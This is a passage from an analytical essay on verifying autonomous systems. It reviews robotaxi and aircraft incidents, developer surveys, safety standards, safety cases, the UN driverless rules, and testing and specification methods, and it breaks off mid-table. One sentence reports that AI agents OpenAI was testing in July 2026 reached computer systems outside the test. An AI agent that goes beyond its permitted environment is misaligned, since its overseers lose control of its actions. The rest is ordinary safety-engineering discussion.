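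The case also shows a limit of current perception. The car had been tracking a person who then disappeared from its view, and the software did not work out where she must be. A general ability to reason about people out of sight would be much harder to build and verify than a rule to stay still. But the rule is enough in this situation, provided the car can tell that it has hit a person.

Cruise's handling of the aftermath was a separate failure. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that one stated reason was its failure to disclose the dragging when it met the DMV the morning after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed these events for the company in a 109-page report, which Koopman (2024) describes as mostly about who knew what and who told whom. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included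 both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the cause to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

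The fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses, and it had not caused this behaviour before. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the road while the stop arm was still out.

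The first known case occurred on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

Telephone engineers met the same kind of problem in the 1980s and called it feature interaction. For example, a feature that forwards calls and one that blocks them may each work alone but conflict when a customer has both. The standard defence is regression testing, which means repeating old tests after every change. A test in which a school bus stayed stopped for long enough might have exposed Waymo's fault.

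Testing every combination of features is much harder, because some features conflict only in particular traffic, and changing the predictions can change when every feature that relies on them takes effect. The school-bus fault is therefore a practical example of the unsolved problem of knowing which test results still hold after a software update.

The update did not end the violations. By 1 December the Austin school district had counted 20 citations, the latest of them after the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district said Waymo had refused its request to stop operating there while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the fault, so some of the rest probably had other causes.

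NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a later incident in Austin. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the same bus.

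Here the car had stopped correctly, and a human check introduced the error. Engineers could reduce that risk by requiring a second assistant's opinion whenever the first assistant's answer would release a car from a legal duty to stop. They would not need new theory, but they would need to know how often assistants make mistakes and how often a second assistant would make the same one.

NHTSA opened another inquiry on 9 November 2026, this time into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents under review had occurred after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. If that improvement lasts, it will suggest that the problem was difficult but solvable with existing methods.

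### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, as eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reported. Waymo cars stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and, according to Mission Local (2025), returned its fleet to the roads the next afternoon.

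The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

An example with invented figures shows why the delays could grow so quickly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the fleet normally sends 10. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. If only one car had been operating in the city, the same staff would have answered its request almost at once.

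The incident therefore supports the claim that fleets fail in ways that single vehicles do not. Each car could follow the reasonable rule of asking for help when unsure and waiting for a reply, and the fleet could still block the streets. Remote assistance normally makes a car safer, but it was a weakness that all the cars shared. So was the mobile network, which the outage also disrupted. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could be much more dangerous after an earthquake, flood or fire.

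None of this requires a new theory of fleets, because engineers have used mathematics to plan for queues since the early telephone exchanges, and reliability engineers have long studied common-cause failures, in which one event disables many units at once. Waymo could have simulated a citywide outage and measured how many requests it produced. As the blackout continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began an update to give every car information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

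Coordinating the stalled cars is a less familiar problem. In a commentary on the blackout, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request for help separately. Computer scientists know how to detect and break this kind of deadlock among programs, but on a street the solution must also leave room for fire engines, pedestrians and other drivers. The evidence on how much the backlog contributed to the gridlock comes mainly from Waymo, which called the outage itself the main cause.

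### Failures that came back in 2026

Of the incidents reviewed here, Waymo's failures at motorway roadworks are the most likely to reflect a gap in the science. In April 2026 a company safety committee began reviewing cases in which its cars had driven into closed construction zones, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* (2026). Waymo stopped motorway rides in May, recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed motorway driving in July.

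In November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on a motorway south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reported that on 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. It restricted motorway driving in its other markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

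NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the earlier incidents. The car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might wrongly prioritise avoiding some other hazard. Recognition is hard to specify because crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles differently at every site, and a list of planned closures will not include emergency work. Harel and colleagues raised a problem similar to that of wrong priorities when they asked how engineers should specify behaviour for a vehicle with competing goals. The school-bus fault was also similar, because the software put clearing the road above staying still.

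Engineers can write down an order of priority, for example that a car must never enter a closed lane except to avoid a collision. They still have to decide how likely a collision must be before the car may enter the lane, and the car has to recognise that the lane is closed. Waymo has the longest driverless record in the industry and had several months to work on this problem. Neglect is therefore a less convincing explanation than it was for Uber, though Waymo may have tested its fix too little. The public documents do not show which explanation is right.

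Flooded roads caused a similar sequence of events. On faster roads, a Waymo car might detect a lane too flooded to cross but slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and every affected car had this update by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026). In May, Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

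Engineers already knew that deep water was dangerous. It is harder to judge the water's depth from its surface and weigh the danger of driving through it against the danger of stopping on a fast road. Restricting where and when the cars drive is a standard method that limits the harm without solving that problem, and it may be good enough for a taxi service.

Other cases from 2026 do not yet support either conclusion. On 23 January a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, so a central question is whether the car should already have been going more slowly. According to the headline of Campbell (2026), NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash had overridden the company's Full Self-Driving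 software, so that crash is poor evidence about how the software drives when nobody intervenes.

### A certified aircraft function without learning

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that conventional software can also fail when its designers make wrong assumptions about people. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automated function called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS had no learned component, and US regulators had certified the aircraft.

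Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within seconds and follow an existing procedure. In the crashes, the pilots faced several alarms at once, a combination that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act. Regulators required new pilot training.

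The aircraft passed an established process and was still dangerous, but this is weaker evidence against classical methods than it first appears. Comparing two sensors is ordinary practice, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two employees had misled the regulator about MCAS, so the process failed partly because people did not follow it honestly. Both Boeing's and Uber's designs also relied on a person to react in time, in Uber's case a bored test driver, and more theory about machine learning would not have removed that weakness.

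The question also applies to software agents, since AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 reached computer systems outside the test.

### How far case reports can be trusted

Investigators study failures, so their reports contain little about the methods that worked. For example, a collision that a braking rule prevents produces no accident report. Some failures are also more likely to be discovered than others. School buses in Austin have cameras that record passing vehicles, but a car that drives unsafely on an empty road may leave no public record.

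Hindsight makes existing methods look more effective than they were. Once an investigator knows that a woman pushed a bicycle across a dark road, the missing test is obvious, but before the crash it was one of many thousands of possible tests. A fairer way to judge the methods would be to give the original design to engineers who had not heard of the crash and see whether their hazard analysis found the fault. None of the official reports on these cases describes such a trial.

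The purpose of an investigation also affects its findings. The NTSB addresses its recommendations to specific organizations. After the Tempe crash, it recommended that NHTSA require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars, as NHTSA (2020) acknowledged in its reply. Recommendations need to be feasible, so investigators have more reason to name a neglected precaution than a theory that does not exist. Recall reports have a different bias because the manufacturer describes its own defect.

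Many readers also know these reports only from summaries. Luu read five news stories about the Cruise investigation, then skimmed the report, and concluded that four of the stories were probably written by people who had not read it.

The table gives a judgement on each main case, subject to those cautions. "Might have caught it" means that the method was available at the time, not that a team using it would certainly have found the fault.

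| Case | Immediate cause | Known method that might have caught it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Software failed to predict a pedestrian's path, and the test driver was not watching | Tracking that does not depend on labels; an independent emergency brake | Specifying what learned perception must recognise |
| Cruise, 2023 | Car pulled over with a person beneath it | Hazard analysis of the fallback | Reasoning about people who are out of sight |
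| School buses, 2025 | New predictions triggered an older feature | Regression tests with stopped buses | Knowing which test results survive an update |
| Power cut, 2025 | Requests for help exceeded staff capacity | Simulation of a citywide outage | Coordinating stalled cars in mixed traffic |
| Motorway roadworks, 2026 | Car missed the closure or gave priority to another hazard | Tests on varied closures; a ban on motorway driving until they succeed | Specifying closures and ranking competing hazards |
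| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | MCAS acted on one faulty sensor, and pilots did not respond as assumed | Comparison of two sensors; realistic simulator tests | Predicting how people respond to several alarms at once |

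## Surveys of practice and the extension of existing standards

Known methods might have caught most of the faults in these incidents if the developers had used them. Engineers who want to extend existing practice step by step therefore have to show that developers use the methods they already have and that new standards can fill the gaps those methods leave.

### What developers report

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025), the fullest survey of developers, analyses answers collected between April and June 2019. The team, which includes two NASA researchers, sent an anonymous questionnaire to professional contacts, mailing lists and more than 300 research paper authors. Of the 129 people who started it, 110 had worked on autonomous systems or used model-based software engineering, in which developers build formal models and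 often generate code from them. About 40 per cent worked on spacecraft, 16 per cent in aviation, 13 per cent for the military and only 9 per cent on cars.

Respondents could skip questions, and about 40 or fewer answered the ones on process and checking:

| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle model | Agile 38%, waterfall 19% | 39 |
| Coding standard | About a quarter used none | 40 |
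| Did the system go through certification? | Yes 24%, no 76% | 41 |
| Which qualities did you check? | Performance 83%, correctness 78%, robustness 61%, safety 56%, security 11% | 36 |
| Did you check the autonomous functions specifically? | Yes 56%, no 22%, not applicable 22% | 32 |

These samples are small. The 39 people who answered the first question were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true figure for agile methods could be between about 25 and 54 per cent.

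Spacecraft do not need the kind of certificate that aviation authorities issue, so the low rate of certification does not prove carelessness. The figure for safety is harder to excuse, because almost half of all respondents said that a failure of their system could be catastrophic or hazardous, yet only 20 of the 36 who answered the later question had checked its safety.

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues conclude that industry has successfully developed safety-critical systems with a substantial degree of autonomy. This is limited evidence for extending existing methods, because developers built only 12 per cent of the autonomous components with machine learning, compared with 35 per cent with explicit rules and 22 per cent with planning software. The team also did not ask for failure rates, so "successfully" means only that the systems were built, without any measure of their safety.

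The difficulties developers reported give some support to Harel and colleagues' claim that many problems would remain even without machine learning. System complexity caused moderate or major difficulty in 67 per cent of the components, and uncertain surroundings did so in 57 per cent. Still, developers specified the requirements for about half the components as they would for ordinary software. The team is repeating the survey, and the share of components that use machine learning is likely to be much higher this time.

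### What researchers recommend

Academic researchers see a similar gap between the methods that exist and the ones people use. Chur and colleagues compared the 247 papers on robot testing in their survey with ISO 29119, a family of international standards for software testing. Only three papers focused on unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. They found none that reported statement or branch testing, in which testers choose inputs that make the program run every line or take every branch. Most researchers test the finished robot, so when it fails they cannot easily tell which part caused the failure.

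Chur and colleagues recommend testing components earlier, agreeing on standard ways to test and report results, and combining simulation with field trials more systematically. But they reviewed published research, and companies have little reason to publish their unit tests, so the findings are better evidence about university robotics than about industry.

Some ordinary methods transfer easily to robots. The review's restaurant robot, for example, must never travel faster than 0.8 metres per second, and must follow every "delivery started" message with "completed" or "failed". A tool called HAROS can turn such rules into tests, varying the timing, order and content of the robot's internal messages to look for a sequence that breaks a rule. But the robot must also recognise a customer's hand gesture, and nobody can write that requirement as a rule about messages.

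Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) reach a more demanding conclusion in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, their report on a June 2024 workshop in the Netherlands. Almost all of the 30 participants came from universities, and most study formal verification or the design of software agents. Farrell and colleagues write that existing standards are poorly suited to systems that adapt, learn and work in open environments. They call for a "step change" in how engineers understand and apply verification, but grant that some of the problems already have solutions that industry has not adopted.

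Their roadmap is slow, with shared test cases, common terms and templates for safety evidence planned for the next ten years, languages for stating what each component assumes and guarantees in 10 to 20 years, and broad acceptance by regulators expected after more than 20. The participants did not explain how they arrived at these dates. Machine learning is "not central" in eight of the eleven case studies they discussed, so these cases, like the 2019 survey, mostly show how well existing methods work on systems that do not learn.

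One exception is a robot that inspects nuclear plants. Its designers gave it a safety system that is physically separate from the main controller and independent of it. The nuclear industry already expected such separation, and the designers applied it to a new kind of machine.

### From broken parts to parts that work badly

Carmakers have extended their standards in several steps, starting from ISO 26262, which covers harm from malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard and assign it a level from A to D. At level D, the target is fewer than 10<sup>-8</sup> dangerous random hardware failures per hour, the same rate that Sifakis sets for safety-critical tasks. Software has no such target, and engineers instead follow prescribed methods, including tests that run every branch of the code.

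Those methods work poorly on a trained network, because what it has learned is in its numerical parameters rather than in the branches of its code. A single image makes a typical network run almost all its code, so engineers could reach nearly full code coverage without learning which pedestrians the network will miss.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every part of a system works as designed, such as a neural network missing a pedestrian in low sun. Under the standard, engineers divide the situations a car can meet into four groups, according to whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous. They look for conditions that trigger bad behaviour, such as glare on a wet road, and then improve the system or restrict its use. They also search for unknown hazardous situations until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

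This partly answers Sifakis and Harel's objection that engineers cannot list every hazard, because ISO 21448 does not assume a complete list. Engineers can also estimate how much is missing, using a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised. If 20 kinds of trigger have each appeared exactly once in 100,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter brings a new kind is about 20 in 100,000. The estimate applies only while traffic stays the same, and it does not indicate how dangerous the new kind will be.

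UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers products that operate without a human driver. It requires developers to write a safety case but does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for road tests. It includes long lists of topics to help developers consider hazards they might have forgotten. Developers must also define indicators that show whether the safety case's claims still hold in service. If one claim is that the car never loses track of a pedestrian for more than half a second, every longer gap is evidence against that claim, even if nobody is hurt.

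ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the ideas in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It covers how engineers should derive safety requirements for such a component, manage its training data and argue that it is safe enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has similarly extended the V-model into a W-shaped process, which adds a middle stage where engineers check the data, the training and the trained network. They then convert the network into software for the aircraft and check that it still behaves as it did before the conversion. The agency's guidance starts with systems that assist people or work with them, whereas driverless cars already carry passengers.

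| Document | Status | What engineers must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | How to specify what a learned component must recognise |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | When they have searched long enough for unknown hazards |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Which evidence is strong enough for each claim |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Provisional specification, 2024 | How a network's error rate relates to the risk of injury |
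| European aviation guidance | Second issue, 2024; draft rules followed in November 2025 | How to approve systems that need no human supervision |

When Harel and colleagues complained in 2020 that standards were missing, UL 4600 was a few months old and ISO 21448 existed only as a provisional specification. For road vehicles, the complaint now applies more to the methods for meeting standards than to the standards themselves. The lack of standards is still a bigger problem for robots, and Chur and colleagues count it among the main obstacles to testing them. Standards for robots have progressed too, for example with a 2024 IEEE standard on designing autonomous systems to fail safely.

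### A safety case for one pedestrian detector

A safety case is a tree of claims. The broadest claim is at the top, narrower claims support it, and each branch should end in evidence. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building the part of the tree that concerns a learned component. Each of its six stages supplies a claim and the evidence for it.

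Suppose a car must not hit anyone on a pedestrian crossing. It travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs about 26 metres to stop. If its camera can see a pedestrian from 40 metres away, the car takes one second to cover the 14 metres before it must start responding. At ten images a second, the detector has ten chances to report the pedestrian in time.

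| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector's task follows from the hazard | The stopping calculation; the stated roads, speeds and weather |
| 2. Requirements | Reporting every pedestrian in at least one of the ten images is enough | Analysis of how the braking system uses the reports |
| 3. Data | The images represent the conditions on those roads | Counts of children, wheelchairs, umbrellas, rain and dusk; checks of the labels |
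| 4. Training | The choice of network and training method suits the task | Records of the alternatives and their results |
| 5. Verification | The trained network meets the requirements | Results on images that the developers never saw |
| 6. Deployment | The network works equally well in the car | Tests with the car's own camera and computer; logs from service |

The fifth stage of the argument is easy to get wrong. Testers should count encounters instead of images, because the detector's misses are not independent. Someone in a dark coat against a dark wall looks much the same in ten successive images. If testers treated the misses as independent, they would calculate that a detector that misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of images would miss the same person ten times in a row only about once in ten trillion encounters.

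If engineers record 3,000 independent encounters and the detector reports every pedestrian in time, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in at most one encounter in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that meets 100,000 pedestrians a day could still miss 100 of them. Most of these misses would not cause a collision, because the pedestrian might be waiting on the pavement or the radar might detect them. But the engineers would need separate evidence that the radar detects pedestrians reliably.

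AMLAS therefore helps engineers find the weak points in their argument but does not remove them. It also already provides patterns for such arguments. Farrell and colleagues expect reusable ones only in 10 to 20 years, so the workshop's roadmap looks too slow on this point.

Safety cases can also create false confidence. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. An independent assessor can reduce this risk, but only if they are willing to reject the safety case.

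In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases in the training of frontier AI models, which would apply the same approach to software agents.

### The United Nations rules

Governments have made the safety case central to their rules for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support the rules. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test tools are credible and monitor their cars' performance in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the two legal texts, they must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a full safety case.

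One of the two texts is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country must put into effect through its own rule-making, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The other, Regulation No. 185, belongs to an older agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. The official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object to No. 185, so it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News, however, expected the rules to enter into force in about a month.

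Even then, no car will automatically be allowed on public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules also exclude driver-assistance systems, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes, so they do not cover software that a driver must supervise, such as the version Tesla sells to customers.

Electrive reports that the rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as an attentive and competent human driver. Nobody has separate crash statistics for such drivers. A regulator could accept a comparison with a simulated attentive driver, such as Waymo's, but would then have to trust the driver model and the simulator.

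After adopting the rules, officials were still working out what evidence to ask for. A guidance document on evidence was due to be restructured and refined by September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A reference document on AI is scheduled for June 2027. According to a later summary on GlobalAutoRegs, officials in a related discussion about replacing physical tests with virtual ones had not settled how to rate a simulation's credibility or how large a safety margin to add for its errors. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but described them as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive proof that the technology works.

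### Koopman's case for extension, and a reply

Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, has argued for extending existing methods for about a decade. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), he and Michael Wagner accepted that learned components, complex requirements and the absence of a driver make the V-model harder to apply. They proposed injecting faults during tests and introducing vehicles in stages, starting with easy conditions. They recommended runtime assurance for complex functions that engineers could not certify.

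Koopman doubts that this extension will be easy. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), he warned that fixing each surprise as it appears may hardly improve safety if there are very many kinds of surprise, each of them rare. Suppose a car meets one dangerous surprise every 100 miles. If there are ten kinds, each occurring once in 1,000 miles, engineers will see nearly all of them within 10,000 miles and can fix them. If there are a million kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a million miles of testing will reveal about 10,000 kinds. Fixing them all would reduce the rate of surprises by only 1 per cent.

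In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and William Widen went further by proposing new definitions of basic safety terms. Existing definitions assume that a person supervises the vehicle and that engineers reduce the risk from hazards they have identified. Koopman also argues that a lower average crash rate is not enough if a car drives negligently or shifts harm onto vulnerable people, such as pedestrians. His position is close to the weak reading of autonomics, because he would keep the framework but revise some of its central concepts.

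A critic can reply that writing a requirement into a standard does not make it possible to meet. For example, governments adopted UN rules with a standard based on an attentive driver before they had finished the guidance on how to show that a system meets it. UL 4600 requires developers to justify every claim, but it cannot supply a method for justifying claims about what a network will recognise in a new city. An assessor may then accept weak evidence because nothing better exists, or reject every product.

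Koopman's side reasonably answers that developers can narrow the claim until the evidence is strong enough. A shuttle travelling at 15 kilometres per hour on a fixed route needs much less evidence than a taxi that goes anywhere. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a procedure and compares it to the way US regulators first approve a drug for limited uses, then widen the approval as results come in. A regulator would approve particular combinations of use and setting, starting with laboratory tests and continuing through closely supervised trials to monitored service.

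Their example is a delivery drone that must land at once if it loses its radio connection, and might land on a delivery robot below. The connection rarely fails in a suburb, so a regulator could approve the drone there first. In a city, concrete buildings block the signal more often. The designers could keep the drone out of the city or add landing zones on rooftops, away from the robots. They can compare these options in a mathematical model before building anything. To do this, they treat the chance of losing the connection as an unknown and calculate how high it can be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

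Bakirtzis and colleagues propose this scheme but have not tried it with a regulator. It suits the drone because one measurable quantity, the chance of losing the connection, accounts for the main difference between suburb and city. Nobody has a short list of the quantities that matter for a learned pedestrian detector, so its makers would have to decide for each new city how much of the old evidence still applied. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' example, little of the evidence carried over even from winter to summer in the same city. A regulator who widened approvals gradually might therefore have to ask for most of the evidence again at each step.

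## What a new foundation would have to provide

A new foundation would be worth building if it helped engineers produce the evidence that the new standards and rules require. The three challenges that Harel and colleagues describe amount to five practical needs. Engineers need a language for specifying conflicting goals, models of the system's surroundings whose error is known, and a measure of how much of the system's behaviour their tests have covered. They also need rules for dividing work between written models and learning, and a way to combine proofs with statistics and renew both after each software update.

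Two other research programmes have pursued similar goals. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, started from formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies systems mathematically and proves properties of them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want all AI systems, including ones more intelligent than people, to have a quantitative safety guarantee.

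### Stating goals that conflict

Traffic rules are written for people, who fill in the details. Under the UK Highway Code, for example, a driver who has overtaken should move back to the left as soon as possible but not cut in. A machine needs a rule that specifies how many metres of clearance count as cutting in, and that number depends on speed, traffic and rain.

Temporal logic is the most developed language for such rules. It adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so engineers can write that a car at a stop sign always waits until the junction is clear. Sifakis and Harel recommend a version that also has "every" and "some", so that one formula can cover all vehicles or all roundabouts. To check a simulated drive, a program replaces "every vehicle" with the vehicles present, then translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number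 of states. The automaton processes the drive step by step and enters a failure state if a car breaks the rule. The same automaton can monitor a real car, as long as the car's perception system supplies the distances and positions in the formula.

Other languages describe the traffic around the car. Traffic sequence charts, which Werner Damm and colleagues developed, express rules as sequences of pictures. If the traffic matches the opening pictures, it must go on to match the later ones. In Scenic, a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, a tester can write that a pedestrian stands near the kerb 20 to 40 metres ahead, and the program generates as many matching scenes as the tester wants.

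A new foundation would also need a way to handle conflicts between goals. In ordinary temporal logic, a drive either satisfies a rule or breaks it, so when two rules conflict, a checker can show only that no drive satisfies both. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend quantitative specifications, which score how well a drive satisfies each rule. If the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from cyclists, a drive with a smallest gap of 2.5 metres might score 0.5, and one with a gap of 1.7 metres would score −0.3. For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook", an idea from Andrea Censi and colleagues, in which engineers also rank the rules. The car then chooses the path that violates the highest-ranked rules least.

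A strict ranking can produce absurd choices. Suppose avoiding collisions ranks above staying out of closed lanes, and a car estimates a two-in-a-million chance of a collision if it keeps its lane and a one-in-a-million chance if it enters a lane closed for roadworks. Under the ranking, the car must enter the roadworks for a gain too small to measure. Engineers could use weights instead, and count entering a closed lane as equal to, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision. But they would have to justify that number, and a weight that suits an empty closed lane at night would be wrong for one where a crew is working. Harel and colleagues suggest starting with weights, priorities and constraints and then watching the system run, but they doubt that anyone can prescribe the right choice for every situation in advance.

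Engineers still lack a way to write trade-offs that vary with circumstances in a form that a regulator can check. They also lack what Harel and colleagues call a formal "trouble ticket" for unspecified behaviour that someone notices. A worker might complain that a delivery vehicle startles people by appearing silently beside them, or splashes them when it crosses a puddle. Programmers can fix either fault by hand, but it is unclear how to turn the complaint into a rule that every later test will check. Both gaps matter most for machines that work among people. A grid controller, by contrast, mostly trades off measured quantities such as cost and spare capacity, and engineers have long had optimisation methods for those.

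### Models of the surroundings with a known error

Every simulation and proof relies on a model of the system's surroundings. Rueß objects to the term "digital twin" because it suggests an exact match with reality, which no model can achieve. Engineers can work with an inexact model if they know how inexact it is.

In hardware and device drivers, engineers usually make the model pessimistic by allowing everything that could happen and some things that could not. Seshia and colleagues warn that in city traffic this would overwhelm engineers with false alarms. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 15 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.5 seconds without braking. In that time, a person running at 3 m/s covers 4.5 metres. If the model lets anyone run into the road at any moment, the car cannot pass within 4.5 metres of a pedestrian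 at this speed, which rules out driving at 10 m/s on most streets with pavements.

A model learned from recordings would let the car pass, because hardly anyone runs into the road, but it is only as good as the recordings. A compromise is to state a range, for example that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 pedestrians will step out, and have the verifier assume the worst value in it. Dalrymple and colleagues would combine strict models of the sensors with looser models of people, which list possible behaviours without predicting one. Human drivers may also become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, so a fleet could make its own model of traffic out of date.

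Seshia and colleagues suggest choosing assumptions that the machine can check while it runs. If a proof assumes that no vehicle ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s², the car can measure how hard vehicles brake. The car may detect a violation too late to avoid a collision, but counting violations across a fleet would show how well the assumption fits real traffic. As of 2017, they could extract such assumptions automatically only in simple cases.

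The same problem arises with a robot's own hardware. In one case study that Farrell and colleagues discuss, engineers wrote 20 formal requirements for a robot arm meant to grasp debris in orbit, then checked the arm both in simulation and on a physical test rig. Some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

That finding is useful, but engineers can't use it to calculate how much confidence a good simulated result justifies. A simulator could reproduce average speeds and gaps between vehicles almost perfectly and still get the frequency of violent braking wrong, so a measure of fit has to depend on the safety question. Visual realism is a poor substitute for such a measure. Sifakis and Harel complain that industrial simulators often emphasise it because they run on game platforms, whose designers never needed a precise account of each vehicle's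 state.

### Measuring how much behaviour the tests cover

The coverage measure that Li and colleagues developed applies only to autopilots that behave rationally and determinately, and current autopilots mostly do not. Other measures sort situations into groups and treat one test as evidence for its whole group.

Metamorphic testing compares a car's behavior in pairs of scenarios whose differences should not affect it, such as the same junction with a red van in place of a blue one. Harel and colleagues propose testing one scenario thoroughly, then quickly extending the result to others with small physical changes. But a change that is irrelevant to people may still affect the software. In 2019, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun showed that stray laser points outside the area the Apollo driving software needed to watch could make it miss obstacles inside that area.

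Sifakis and Harel describe another method, which links vehicles whenever a traffic rule constrains them together. Three cars following one another have the same links on a bridge as in a tunnel, so if their speeds and gaps are similar, the two situations count as one. This is sensible for testing decisions but of little use for testing perception, since a camera may work well on the bridge and badly in the tunnel.

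Testers can also measure how many combinations of conditions their tests cover. Ten conditions, such as weather, light and road surface, with five values each give almost 10 million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. This measure is exact and takes little effort, but it supports a claim of safety only if no failure depends on three or more conditions at once, and nobody has shown that for driving.

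Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of verification from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof concise enough for people to check. Tests with random variation are at level 3, and tools that search automatically for failures are at levels 4 and 5. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, where testers who stop after a limited time can calculate how much they have left uncovered. That is realistic for a controller with five measured inputs, but for a camera, somebody would first have to define the set of all possible street scenes.

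### Dividing the work between models and learning

Harel and colleagues list several patterns for joining written models to learned components:

| Pattern | How the parts divide the work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
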